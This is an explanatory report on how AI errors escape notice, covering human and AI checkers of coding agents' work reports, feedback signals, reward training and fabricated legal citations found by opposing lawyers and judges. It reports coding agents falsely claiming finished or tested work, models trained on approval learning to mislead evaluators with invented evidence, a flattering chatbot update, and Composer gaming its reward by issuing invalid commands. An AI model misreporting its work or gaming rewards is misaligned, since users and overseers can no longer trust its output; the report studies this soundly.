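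Sources can also mislead people. In an experiment by Chanda and colleagues, doctors usually abandoned a correct answer when they thought a cited passage supported the AI's wrong one.

A check can also fail because the person chooses a poor method. *Beyond checking* (Wei and Shang, 2026) describes a study in which 15 students used an older version of ChatGPT for two tasks that contained plausible falsehoods. The students could question the chatbot again or consult other sources. Seven failed the first task despite checking. Wei and Shang note that asking the same model to reconsider may reveal an inconsistency, but the model may also just repeat the unsupported claim.

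### AI checkers

An AI checker can inspect more material than most people have time to read. OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024), an early example, wrote critiques of AI-generated code to help human reviewers find bugs, though it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist.

FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, checks the reports that coding agents write about their work. It receives a report and the record of everything the agent did, including its commands and their results. It picks out the claims that the record could confirm or contradict, then looks for the relevant evidence.

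FaithDetector bases this search on the four kinds of false claim in Yang and colleagues' catalogue. If the agent reports that a feature is complete, for example, FaithDetector looks for evidence that the agent finished every required part. If the agent reports that a test passed, FaithDetector checks the actual result and which version of the program the agent tested. It then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the evidence and a reason.

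One report described a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page. The code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector caught the difference, but GPT-6 Astra missed it when Yang and colleagues simply asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

The comparison of the two methods used 2,356 claims that human annotators had already judged. Both methods had access to the same reports and records, and neither had information about whether the user had later objected. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

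| | Plain request | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, of 484 | 289 (59.71%) | 421 (86.98%) |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, of 1,872 | 78 (4.2%) | 42 (2.2%) |
| Share of alarms that were right (precision) | 78.75% | 90.93% |

FaithDetector caught more false claims and raised fewer false alarms than the plain request, so it was better at telling true claims from false ones. The comparison doesn't show why, because the plain request lacked both the catalogue and the instruction to check the report claim by claim. That instruction might account for much of the improvement.

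Some of FaithDetector's false alarms came from requiring too much proof. In one case, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file. According to the record, the file had not existed before and the command had succeeded. The annotators accepted this as enough evidence because the command normally creates that file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file afterwards.

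False alarms would also make up a larger share of FaithDetector's alarms if a smaller share of agents' claims were unfaithful. About a fifth of the claims in the test were unfaithful. If only 20 in 1,000 were, and FaithDetector kept the same error rates, it would catch about 17 of them and wrongly flag about 22 true claims, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

### What AI checkers can miss

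FaithDetector needs a record of what happened. Coding agents usually leave one, but a chatbot's answer about a refund policy doesn't come with one, so a checker would need the policy itself. Even a full record may not be enough. If an agent has tested a plugin only with a simulated client, a checker can point out that nobody has tested it with the real program, but can't tell whether the plugin would work there.

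A checker may also miss the same errors as the model it checks. When Mehta ran coding agents repeatedly on the same bug, they often failed every time, and a checker built on the same model could misread the problem in the same way. In the research group Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), models preferred their own output to better human work. FaithDetector's results provide little evidence about this risk because its checker used an OpenAI model, while most of the sessions in SWE-chat, the source of the reports, came from Anthropic's Claude Code.

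The human annotations used as the answer key may contain errors too, and Yang and colleagues warn that FaithDetector may share some of them. The 86.98% also covers only the claims that the annotators identified and could settle. Both problems could make FaithDetector look better than it is.

People who rely on AI to check facts may also get worse at doing it themselves. MIT News describes a month-long study of people who used chatbots to verify news. According to Digital Watch's *MIT study warns of AI reliance in news verification*, the 67 participants were 21% more accurate at detecting false information with a chatbot's help, but their unaided performance on new items declined. The study concerned false news, so it is only indirect evidence about errors in AI output.

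Better reports could make some of this checking unnecessary. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents should state which version they tested, under what conditions, and what remains unchecked. In the plugin case, the agent could have reported that the plugin started with a simulated client but that nobody had yet tried it with the real program, so the user would have known what to test. Nobody has tested whether reports like this change what users accept.

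### More checks or better checks?

Of the aids described here, only a specific warning clearly made people check more often, and only for one of two tasks. Everyone in the 2024 experiment already had to judge every answer, so the warning there may have made people read more critically rather than check more often.

There is better evidence that search results and descriptions of an AI's weaknesses help people catch errors when they check. In one experiment, money and immediate feedback also helped people reject a chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles, but the experiment could not show whether they checked more often or more carefully.

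If a user checks 40% of failures and notices half of the ones they check, they detect 20% of all failures. A warning that raised the checking rate to 60% would raise the detection rate to 30%. A search tool that instead helped the user notice 80% of the failures they check would raise the detection rate to 32%. With both, the user would detect 48% of failures.

An AI checker can help more if it runs automatically, because the user no longer has to decide what to check. Software that screens every reference in a submitted paper has the same advantage. If a checker flagged 87% of failures and the user acted on 90% of its correct alarms, the user would catch 78% of failures. If false alarms led the user to ignore half of all alarms, the user would catch about 44%.

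## Do unnoticed failures show up in product data and user feedback?

Unnoticed failures mostly don't show up in product data or user feedback, because a user who misses an error behaves much like one who received a correct answer. A model whose errors are harder to see can therefore look better in product data, and training on that data can reward those errors.

### What the user has to notice

The table covers the main signals that developers collect, and what a user must have noticed before each one registers a failure.

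| Signal | What the user has to notice | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs down | That the answer is bad, usually while it is still on the screen | Dislike of a correct answer |
| Written complaint | A fault, clearly enough to describe it | A misunderstanding |
| Pushback in the chat | A fault, before the conversation ends | A change of mind |
| Retry | That the first answer won't do | Wanting a second version |
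| Rejected or deleted code | A fault or a poor fit | A change of plan |
| No return visit | That the product isn't worth using | Having no further need for it |
| Cancellation | That the product isn't worth paying for | Price, or a better rival |
| Bad app review | A fault annoying enough to tell strangers about | Crashes, adverts or fees |

A missed failure can count as a success in product data. Someone who receives a convincing wrong answer may press thumbs up, copy the text and come back the next day. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) warn in *Reading Between the Lines* that any measure based on feedback has this limit, since users can be satisfied with a subtly wrong answer and annoyed by a correct one they don't understand. Baumann and colleagues raise a similar caution about code acceptance, since people who commit more of an agent's code may just be checking it less closely.

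Only 12% of the failures in the ChatGPT conversations that Potts and Sudhof studied were visible in what users wrote. A developer looking for complaints, corrections or angry messages would have missed the rest, whether or not users had noticed them.

Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the users' questions to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the vast majority of the remaining failures were still "invisible". The lower failure rate is informative, but the share of invisible failures doesn't show whether users would notice them, because no user had a chance to see the new answers and object.

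### How often users give feedback

Nam and colleagues measured feedback on a coding assistant that Google's developers use. Over nine weeks in 2025, a sample of 372 developers sent it about 36,000 messages. They rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%, and left at least one rating in 2% of conversations.

Many more people have given feedback at some point. In a survey of 526 users reported in *Constraining Participation* (2024), 400 had rated a chatbot's answer with a thumbs up or down, and 152 had written comments. The two results are compatible, because someone who has rated one answer in a thousand still counts as having given feedback. Of 78 people who explained why they hadn't given feedback, 27 didn't know they could.

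Users comment more often in the chat itself. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found feedback in the user's own words in 454 of 1,000 conversations from one collection and 485 of 1,000 from another. Those samples excluded conversations with only one user message, where such feedback is impossible.

Nam and colleagues used an AI model to judge the tone of each message that followed a reply. About 7% of all messages were negative and 1% positive, so this method produced more than 13 times as many signals as the rating buttons. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 85% of the negative labels. The method captures many reactions that users never recorded as ratings, but a developer who hasn't noticed a fault has no reason to sound annoyed about it. The angry messages that Yang and colleagues counted after false work reports came from users who had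 already challenged the report.

App reviews contain few complaints about false output. For *My AI is Lying to Me*, Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025) collected 3 million reviews of 90 apps with AI features. Keyword searches reduced these to about 20,000 that might describe an AI error. The researchers read 1,000 of them and confirmed 350 reports of false, invented or nonsensical output.

Massenon and colleagues report a rate of 1.75% (350 of 20,000 reviews). They read only 1,000 of the 20,000, so that rate is a minimum. The true number depends on how they chose the 1,000, which they describe in two ways. If they chose at random, the 20,000 would contain about 7,000 such reports, or 0.23% of all the reviews. If they read the reviews their software ranked as most promising, the total could be much closer to 350, or about 0.01% of all the reviews.

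Reviews that reported these errors averaged 1.8 stars, compared with 3.9 for the apps overall, so developers have a commercial reason to fix the errors that users notice. But many of the complaints were about errors that are easy to see, such as a travel guide that called Paris the capital of England. Nonsensical or irrelevant output made up 25% of the reports, and fabricated information only 15%.

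### A worse model with fewer complaints

Suppose a developer is choosing between two models. Model A fails on 10% of outputs, and users notice 60% of those failures. Model B fails on 14% of outputs, but its errors are more convincing, so users notice only 30% of them.

| Share of all outputs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10% | 14% |
| Failures that users notice | 6% | 4.2% |
| Failures that users miss | 4% | 9.8% |

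If users report noticed failures equally often for both models, a developer who switches from A to B will see complaints fall by 30% while unnoticed failures more than double.

B looks better as long as its failure rate times its detection rate is below A's 6%. With a failure rate of 14%, this happens when users notice less than

6% / 14% ≈ 43%

of B's failures. If they noticed half, they would notice failures in 7% of outputs, and complaints would correctly favour A. Complaints also give the right ranking whenever users notice the same share of both models' failures, even if that share is small. The trouble comes from a difference in detection, which complaint counts can't reveal.

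A difference in users' willingness to complain can also change the ranking. If B's users were 1.5 times as likely to report a failure they had noticed, B would get slightly more complaints than A, and the developer would choose the better model by luck.

To correct the ranking, the developer needs either the failure rate or the detection rate. Experts could check a random sample of outputs, including ones nobody complained about. With 1,000 outputs from each model, they would expect to find about 100 failures for A and 140 for B. That difference of four percentage points would have a margin of error of about three points, so the check would favour A. With 200 outputs from each, the margin would be more than six points, and the check might easily miss the difference.

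The experts must also catch errors that users miss. If they skim the outputs as users do and find only 60% of A's failures and 30% of B's, they will get the same wrong ranking. Alternatively, a test with planted errors could estimate the detection rates. Dividing 6% by 60% and 4.2% by 30% then gives the true failure rates of 10% and 14%, if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

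The same problem affects comparisons between subjects. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often see that something doesn't work. An AI developer who ranks problems by complaints may spend too much effort on coding and too little on subjects where users can't judge the answers.

### Errors that users notice too late

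Suppose someone asks a chatbot in March whether they can deduct a home office from their taxes. The answer is wrong, but they follow it and receive a demand for payment in September. The product data shows a short conversation with no complaint or retry, and a return visit the next day. By September the user may not remember which tool they asked, and they are more likely to contact the tax office than to find the old conversation and rate it.

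Developers mostly use signals that arrive much sooner. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, usually receives user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. After a flawed ChatGPT update in April 2025, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

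Return visits and cancellations cover longer periods but reveal little about individual errors. Nam and colleagues found that developers whose messages had been more negative in one four-week period were less likely to use the assistant in the next, but the correlation was only 0.15. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied new users of Meta's AI chatbot. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of first-day replies rated thumbs down was associated with 7% lower odds of being active in the second week. With a baseline return rate of 80%, that would mean a drop to about 79%. Neither correlation shows that bad answers drove users away. Since answers that users openly disliked are only weakly linked to return visits, errors that nobody noticed are unlikely to be detectable in return visits.

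Code is a partial exception because projects keep a history of changes, while few people keep a record of the advice they have followed. When a bug appears weeks later, a developer can often trace it to the change that introduced it, and sometimes to the agent session that made the change.

### Training a model on approval

Developers also use feedback to train models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, a second model, called a *reward model*, learns to predict their judgements, and training adjusts the first model so that its outputs get higher predicted scores. If people approve outputs with errors they didn't notice, training can make such errors more common.

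In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. For the passage questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, because their evaluators usually relied on a few simple tests of their own.

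They then recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each passage answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which outputs came from the trained model. The last two columns cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
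|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose. With the general reward model, the share of wrong answers that evaluators rejected fell from 53% to 30%, almost as large a drop as between models A and B.

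The errors had become harder to find. Laziness doesn't explain the change, since the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, up from 540). Wrong programs were often less readable and passed every test the evaluators wrote. For the passages, the trained model's invented evidence was more convincing, and one evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model gave more correct outputs, and its wrong ones misled evaluators far less often.

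#### Problems with the experiment

The result is weaker than it first appears. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the model had received only the beginning of each passage during training. In about 86% to 88% of cases, this part didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The programming model received about a third of its problems in shortened form, and a limit on answer length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

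Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using the full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy barely rose above chance. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators or rerun the other two versions.

The criticism seriously weakens the study as evidence about standard training, where a company would normally give both models the passage. It matters less for live feedback, because a user who rates a summary without opening the source is in much the same position as the reward model that never saw the passage. But the model that wrote the summary usually has the source, so it can often please the user with an accurate summary. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to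 mislead, and note that training on user feedback has already had this effect in real products.

### Companies that train on live signals

Han and colleagues trained versions of Meta's chatbot to attract more heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. In a live test, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts than the original, but its average helpfulness score fell by 16%. A less strongly trained version received 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%.

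The strongly trained version also said goodbye too often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so training rewarded closing phrases. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye repeatedly. The reward model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom react warmly to them. An honest "I don't know" might receive low scores for the same reason, though Han and colleagues didn't test this.

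OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar problem in the April update to ChatGPT. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward, along with other changes. The new model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It had done well in a trial with a small number of users, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company believes the ratings probably contributed to the problem, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

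Cursor can release a newly trained version of Composer, its coding model, every five hours. Jackson and colleagues convert users' responses into rewards, which depend partly on the edits the model makes. In one test, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Composer also learned some unwanted habits. The system at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at the task. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written.

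Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get work done. That is true of a model that stops editing, which users can see and the company noticed in its own data, but less so of an insecure database query that works in every ordinary case. If the user keeps the edit and doesn't complain, it would score as good work on both measures in Cursor's test.

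Cursor also uses live data to train Tab, its autocomplete model. One new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but users had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss. These figures don't measure whether the accepted code contained fewer errors.

The three companies' accounts show that models learn to exploit live signals. They don't establish that this made unnoticed errors more common, because none of them compares how often users noticed errors before and after the training.

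### Can a billion users make up for missed errors?

Some users do check AI output, and a very large product can receive reports of an error even if only a tiny share of those users report it. Potts and Sudhof cite an estimate that ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. If the same mistake about a medicine appeared in one answer in 100,000, it would appear 26,000 times a day. If users noticed it 20% of the time, and 1% of those who noticed it pressed thumbs down, the company would receive 52 extra thumbs-downs a day.

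Those 52 ratings would be lost among millions of others, but the company could notice them if it grouped answers by subject. If 0.3% of answers normally get a thumbs down, the 26,000 answers about this medicine would get about 78 a day. The mistake would raise that to about 130, far more than chance would explain. Having many users helps here because they miss the error more or less at random, so each has a fair chance of catching it.

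If the mistake is so plausible that only one user in 10,000 notices it, the company would receive about one extra thumbs-down every 38 days, which nobody could distinguish from the usual 78 a day. Adding users won't produce any reports of a mistake that no user can recognise.

Most errors in the experiments described earlier were not that hard to notice. Even in the hardest coding task, 8% of participants fixed the planted error, and people who consulted a faulty chatbot about puzzles overruled more than a quarter of its wrong answers. With enough users, errors like these should produce some reports. But when ten marketing and sales professionals reviewed AI-written analyses, there was at least one flaw that none of them noticed. People in experiments also usually know more about what to look for than ordinary users do.

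Data from many users can reveal some failures quickly. OpenAI began releasing its flattering model on a Thursday, and by Sunday data from wider use, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. But flattery can recur across many conversations, and users can recognise it without looking anything up. Wide use is less likely to reveal a wrong total in one person's private spreadsheet, because the error appears once and no other user can report it.

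Collecting more data also doesn't correct the comparison between models A and B, because B gets fewer complaints even though it is the worse model. Suppose users report 5% of the failures they notice. With 10,000 outputs from each model, the developer would expect 30 complaints about A and 21 about B, a gap that could easily be chance. With a million outputs each, the numbers would be about 3,000 and 2,100, and the developer could be almost certain that B attracts fewer complaints. Similarly, Han and colleagues could detect the rise in heart reactions because they had at least a million prompts for each version.

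A large user base may help most when a few users know far more than the rest. One pharmacist who recognises a wrong dose can expose an error that thousands of others accepted, but only if the company investigates the report instead of just counting it as a thumbs-down. Of the 152 people in *Constraining Participation* who had written feedback, only 17 seem to have received any follow-up, though a company can act on a report without replying to it.

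## Who finds fabricated output that the user missed?

When a lawyer files a fabricated citation, an opposing lawyer often finds it, and sometimes a judge does. Outside court, journalists and people described in the false output have found fabrications. All of these are *downstream third parties*, meaning people, other than the user, who receive or rely on the AI output. Their discoveries can't show what share of missed failures third parties catch. The penalty usually falls on the person who used the AI, not on the company that built it.

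### Thirteen non-existent cases in two days

In October 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false AI-generated citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge had earlier imposed sanctions that ended the case. This description fits a trademark suit that the toy company Flycatcher brought against a group of companies and individuals. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla describes in detail how the errors came to light.

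Steven Feldman represented Affable, one of the defendants. On 20 June 2025 he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims against it. Two days later Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed him a list of errors. At least thirteen of the cited cases did not exist, and eight real ones did not contain the words Feldman had quoted.

MacMull told Feldman to withdraw the brief and explain himself to the court. Feldman instead asked MacMull to check a new draft, then falsely claimed that he had already told the court. MacMull wrote to the judge on 26 June.

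Feldman made further errors in two later filings. In one, he wrongly attributed a quotation to *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 decision in which a New York judge penalised two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The court caught this error itself. The judge looked more closely at the filings because Feldman's prose had changed so sharply between them, and a Google search showed that the quotation came from an article about *Mata*. MacMull found the other error, a non-existent case in a proposed reply brief.

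Although MacMull and Feldman both wanted the court to dismiss Flycatcher's claims, MacMull said that his professional duties required him to report the errors. Feldman said he had put the first brief through several AI tools but never checked all the citations himself.

### Errors that the other side missed

Opposing lawyers don't always check the citations in a brief. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a 2026 appeal in New York by a woman who was suing a landowner and the city because, she said, she had tripped on a loose brick. While preparing for the hearing, the judges noticed that her lawyer's brief contained at least three citations to apparently fictitious cases and ten others that misrepresented the law. Neither the landowner's lawyer nor the city's had raised the problem. The city's lawyer explained that she had concentrated on the part of the brief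 about the city.

In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, also from 2026, a federal appeals court found that about half of the cases cited in a brief either did not exist or were wrongly presented as the court's own decisions. The judges suggested that the opposing lawyers, who represented the government, could have been more diligent. Lawyers have no general duty to investigate their opponents' filings, but UIC Law Library sees a trend in recent rulings towards expecting them to check every citation.

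A court also found the errors in a Delaware case. In November 2026, a magistrate judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers over fabricated authorities in a brief from the previous year, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. A third lawyer, who said he had received the brief at the last minute, took responsibility for its errors and was not fined.

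An opponent who also relies on unchecked AI output is less likely to expose the other side's errors. In a Mississippi dispute over a lawyer's fees, both sides filed briefs with AI-created errors. The judge removed all four lawyers from the case, as Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs* reported in June 2026.

Judges miss errors too. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* describes a Georgia divorce case in which the husband's lawyer drafted the court's order, a common practice in busy courts. The trial judge signed the order even though it relied on apparently fake cases. An appeals court later cancelled it, but it would probably still stand if the wife had not appealed.

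### Fabrications outside court

In May 2026 the *New York Times* exposed false quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects public discourse. According to Scientific American, the author acknowledged that AI had fabricated or misattributed more than half a dozen quotations. In a similar case mentioned by Axios, a reporter who covered AI lost his job after publishing invented quotations in a story about an AI agent.

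The subject of a fabrication is sometimes best placed to notice it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that the website News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months. An ordinary reader would have had little reason to doubt the names, but the EFF knew who worked there. The technology blog Techdirt published the EFF's account in June 2026.

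The consulting firm KPMG published a major report on AI that was full of AI hallucinations, according to *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026). Hale also reports that GPTZero has warned of rising numbers of fabricated citations, though its detection business gives it a commercial reason to look for them.

### Why some readers catch what users missed

An opposing lawyer can gain a lot by finding a fabrication, because it damages the other side's argument and credibility. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that lawyers have also learned to ask courts to have them compensated for the time they spend contesting filings that contain fabrications. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered fake citations in their filing.

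Opposing lawyers also have the training to read the cited cases, and often need to read them to reply. They can easily check whether a case exists, because a legal citation gives the volume and page where the case was published. Feldman cited one of his non-existent cases as 908 F.3d 49, which means page 49 of volume 908 in the third series of the *Federal Reporter*. That page belongs to a real decision about an unrelated criminal conviction, so anyone who looked it up would see that Feldman's case wasn't there.

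Not everyone has equal access to these records. Feldman said he had given up one legal database because of its cost. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point out in *Who Checks the Citations?* that people who represent themselves usually lack access to commercial databases. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes free tools from the nonprofit Free Law Project for checking AI's legal work against court records.

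Searching for a cited case won't expose every error. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court's observation that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. As with misused scientific references, someone has to read the source to catch these.

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI could do this work. They assembled 1,300 passages, most of them from real court briefs, in which about a quarter of the citations contained an error. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with access to legal search tools, caught 84.4% of the errors. But judging from its overall score, only about two in five of the errors it flagged were real. It also caught only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because it could not always get page numbers from public sources. Newer models may do better, but they would still need the records.

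#### Output that no such reader sees

Much AI output never reaches anyone who is likely to check it. The table compares five kinds of output.

| Output | Who else sees it | Their reason to look for errors | What they can check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court brief | Opposing lawyers and a judge | They must answer it or rule on it | Published decisions |
| News article | The people it quotes | Their reputation | What they actually said |
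| Consultancy report | The client, and outside specialists if it is public | Money or professional interest | The cited works |
| Internal analysis | Colleagues | Often weak, unless their own work depends on it | Company data, if they have access |
| Private advice | Often nobody | None | Nothing |

Errors in private advice can still come to light if the user acts on it. If someone asks a chatbot whether they can sue their employer and then files a claim, the employer's lawyer may look up the cases the chatbot cited. But if the chatbot wrongly says they have no claim, they may never file one, and no lawyer or judge will see the mistake. Errors in internal analysis can also go untraced. If a sales forecast is off by a fifth, managers can blame the economy or a competitor and never look for the AI's faulty formula.

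### What the number of known cases can't show

The largest collection of court cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, which the researcher Damien Charlotin started in 2025. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on AI-hallucinated content, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

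Most of the filers are not lawyers. When Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October, 885 of the 1,492 US entries involved people who represented themselves and 587 involved lawyers. A smaller British collection shows a similar pattern. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers and law firms. The rest were mixed or unclear.

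Charlotin's database doesn't record who found each error. Bloomberg Government says opposing lawyers often find the errors and judges sometimes do, but no published study appears to have counted how often each group does. Stanford CIS (2025), a research centre on internet law, read the court orders behind 114 US cases to identify the lawyers and firms responsible. Researchers could use the same orders to count who found the errors, at least where the judge explains how they were found.

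Even knowing who found each reported fabrication would not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many fabrications were missed. The database would gain 500 cases whether third parties caught half of 1,000 filings containing fabrications or one in twenty of 10,000.

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, compares an earlier total of about 955 US cases with the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, and estimates one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. Clio acknowledges that the true number is almost certainly higher because some errors go undetected. The 40 million also include cases in which nobody used AI, so the figure is a poor measure of how often AI-assisted filings contain errors.

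The database also leaves out many errors that courts did notice. *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, notes that most US cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach the commercial database Westlaw. Other errors went unnoticed for years. Liu and colleagues' agent found several citation errors in briefs that lawyers had submitted to state supreme courts before AI chatbots existed.

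#### Rising and falling counts

The number of known court cases involving AI hallucinations rose from 149 to 690 in about six months of 2025. More lawyers may have been using AI, the AI may have been making more errors, or people may have been looking harder. In *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), eDiscovery Today doubts that better searching explains the rise, because better searching should also have turned up many cases from 2023 and 2024. That argument is reasonable for searches of court decisions, but it doesn't cover fabrications that judges and opposing lawyers overlooked in those years, since no decision would mention them.

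The number of cases now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools.

The fall may shrink as he finds more decisions. In spring 2026, he told Scientific American that the total had levelled off at around 350 to 400 decisions a quarter, but both quarters he could have meant now have well over 400. The database also grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November. Only 117 of its cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries were decisions from earlier quarters.

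A lasting fall in the count could mean that AI models are inventing fewer cases or that users are removing more of them before filing. If false quotations are replacing invented cases, the count could also fall because opposing lawyers and judges miss more of the errors.

Liu and colleagues tested the models separately from the court cases, which avoids this problem. They gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT's standard model. The share of citations that were fabricated fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The test didn't include 2026 models, so it doesn't contradict Charlotin's explanation, but it shows that newer models don't always fabricate fewer citations.

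Newer models also cited less famous cases and put more citations in each document. The typical case that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited by other courts more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for GPT-4o. A lawyer may remember what a landmark case decided, but will have to look up an obscure one.

### Who pays for the discovery

The burden falls first on whoever checks the output. A magistrate judge in New York who found five nonexistent cases in a motion complained that he had to research lawyers' misuse of AI when he should have been resolving a routine matter. A judge in Texas wrote that her court, one of the busiest in the country, had few resources to spare for finding such errors. Bloomberg Government reports both complaints.

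Courts sometimes make the party that filed the errors repay the other side for dealing with them. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a 2025 ruling that awarded fees for the work a plaintiff's lawyer did on citation errors in the defendant's motion. The judge let the defendant refile the motion without the fabricated cases but did not allow new ones in their place.

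Such awards are probably the exception. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill AI found only 158 with a recorded payment of more than a dollar. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. These payments include fines as well as fees, so some of the money did not go to the people who found the errors.

Clients can lose far more than their lawyers do. Judge Failla entered judgment against Affable as a sanction for Feldman's conduct, without deciding whether Flycatcher's claims were right. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remedy would presumably be to sue Feldman for malpractice.

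Fabricated output also harms other people, though less. Ontario's legal regulator had to bring a disciplinary case over fabricated citations, and the lawyer must repay $31,150 of its costs, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a New York judge's warning that fake decisions can harm the reputations of the real judges whose names appear on them.

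### Does the blame reach the developer?

Court decisions often don't identify the AI tool that made the error. In Vaquill AI's count of 587 US entries involving lawyers, 321 list the tool as "Implied", 145 list it as "Unidentified", and 117 (20%) name one. Of those 117, about 57 name ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 name Claude, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product designed for lawyers.

Even when a user names the tools, it may be unclear which one was at fault. Feldman mentioned several, including the research service vLex and the citation checker Paxton AI, and gave inconsistent accounts of how he had used them. Judge Failla concluded that AI had produced the fake cases but could not establish at what stage, so a developer would not learn from her opinion whether its product had generated any of them.

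Courts usually penalize the user, even when they know which AI tool was responsible. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony for a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The legal news site Above the Law defends this approach, arguing that AI makes mistakes but lawyers are to blame when fake cases end up in court.

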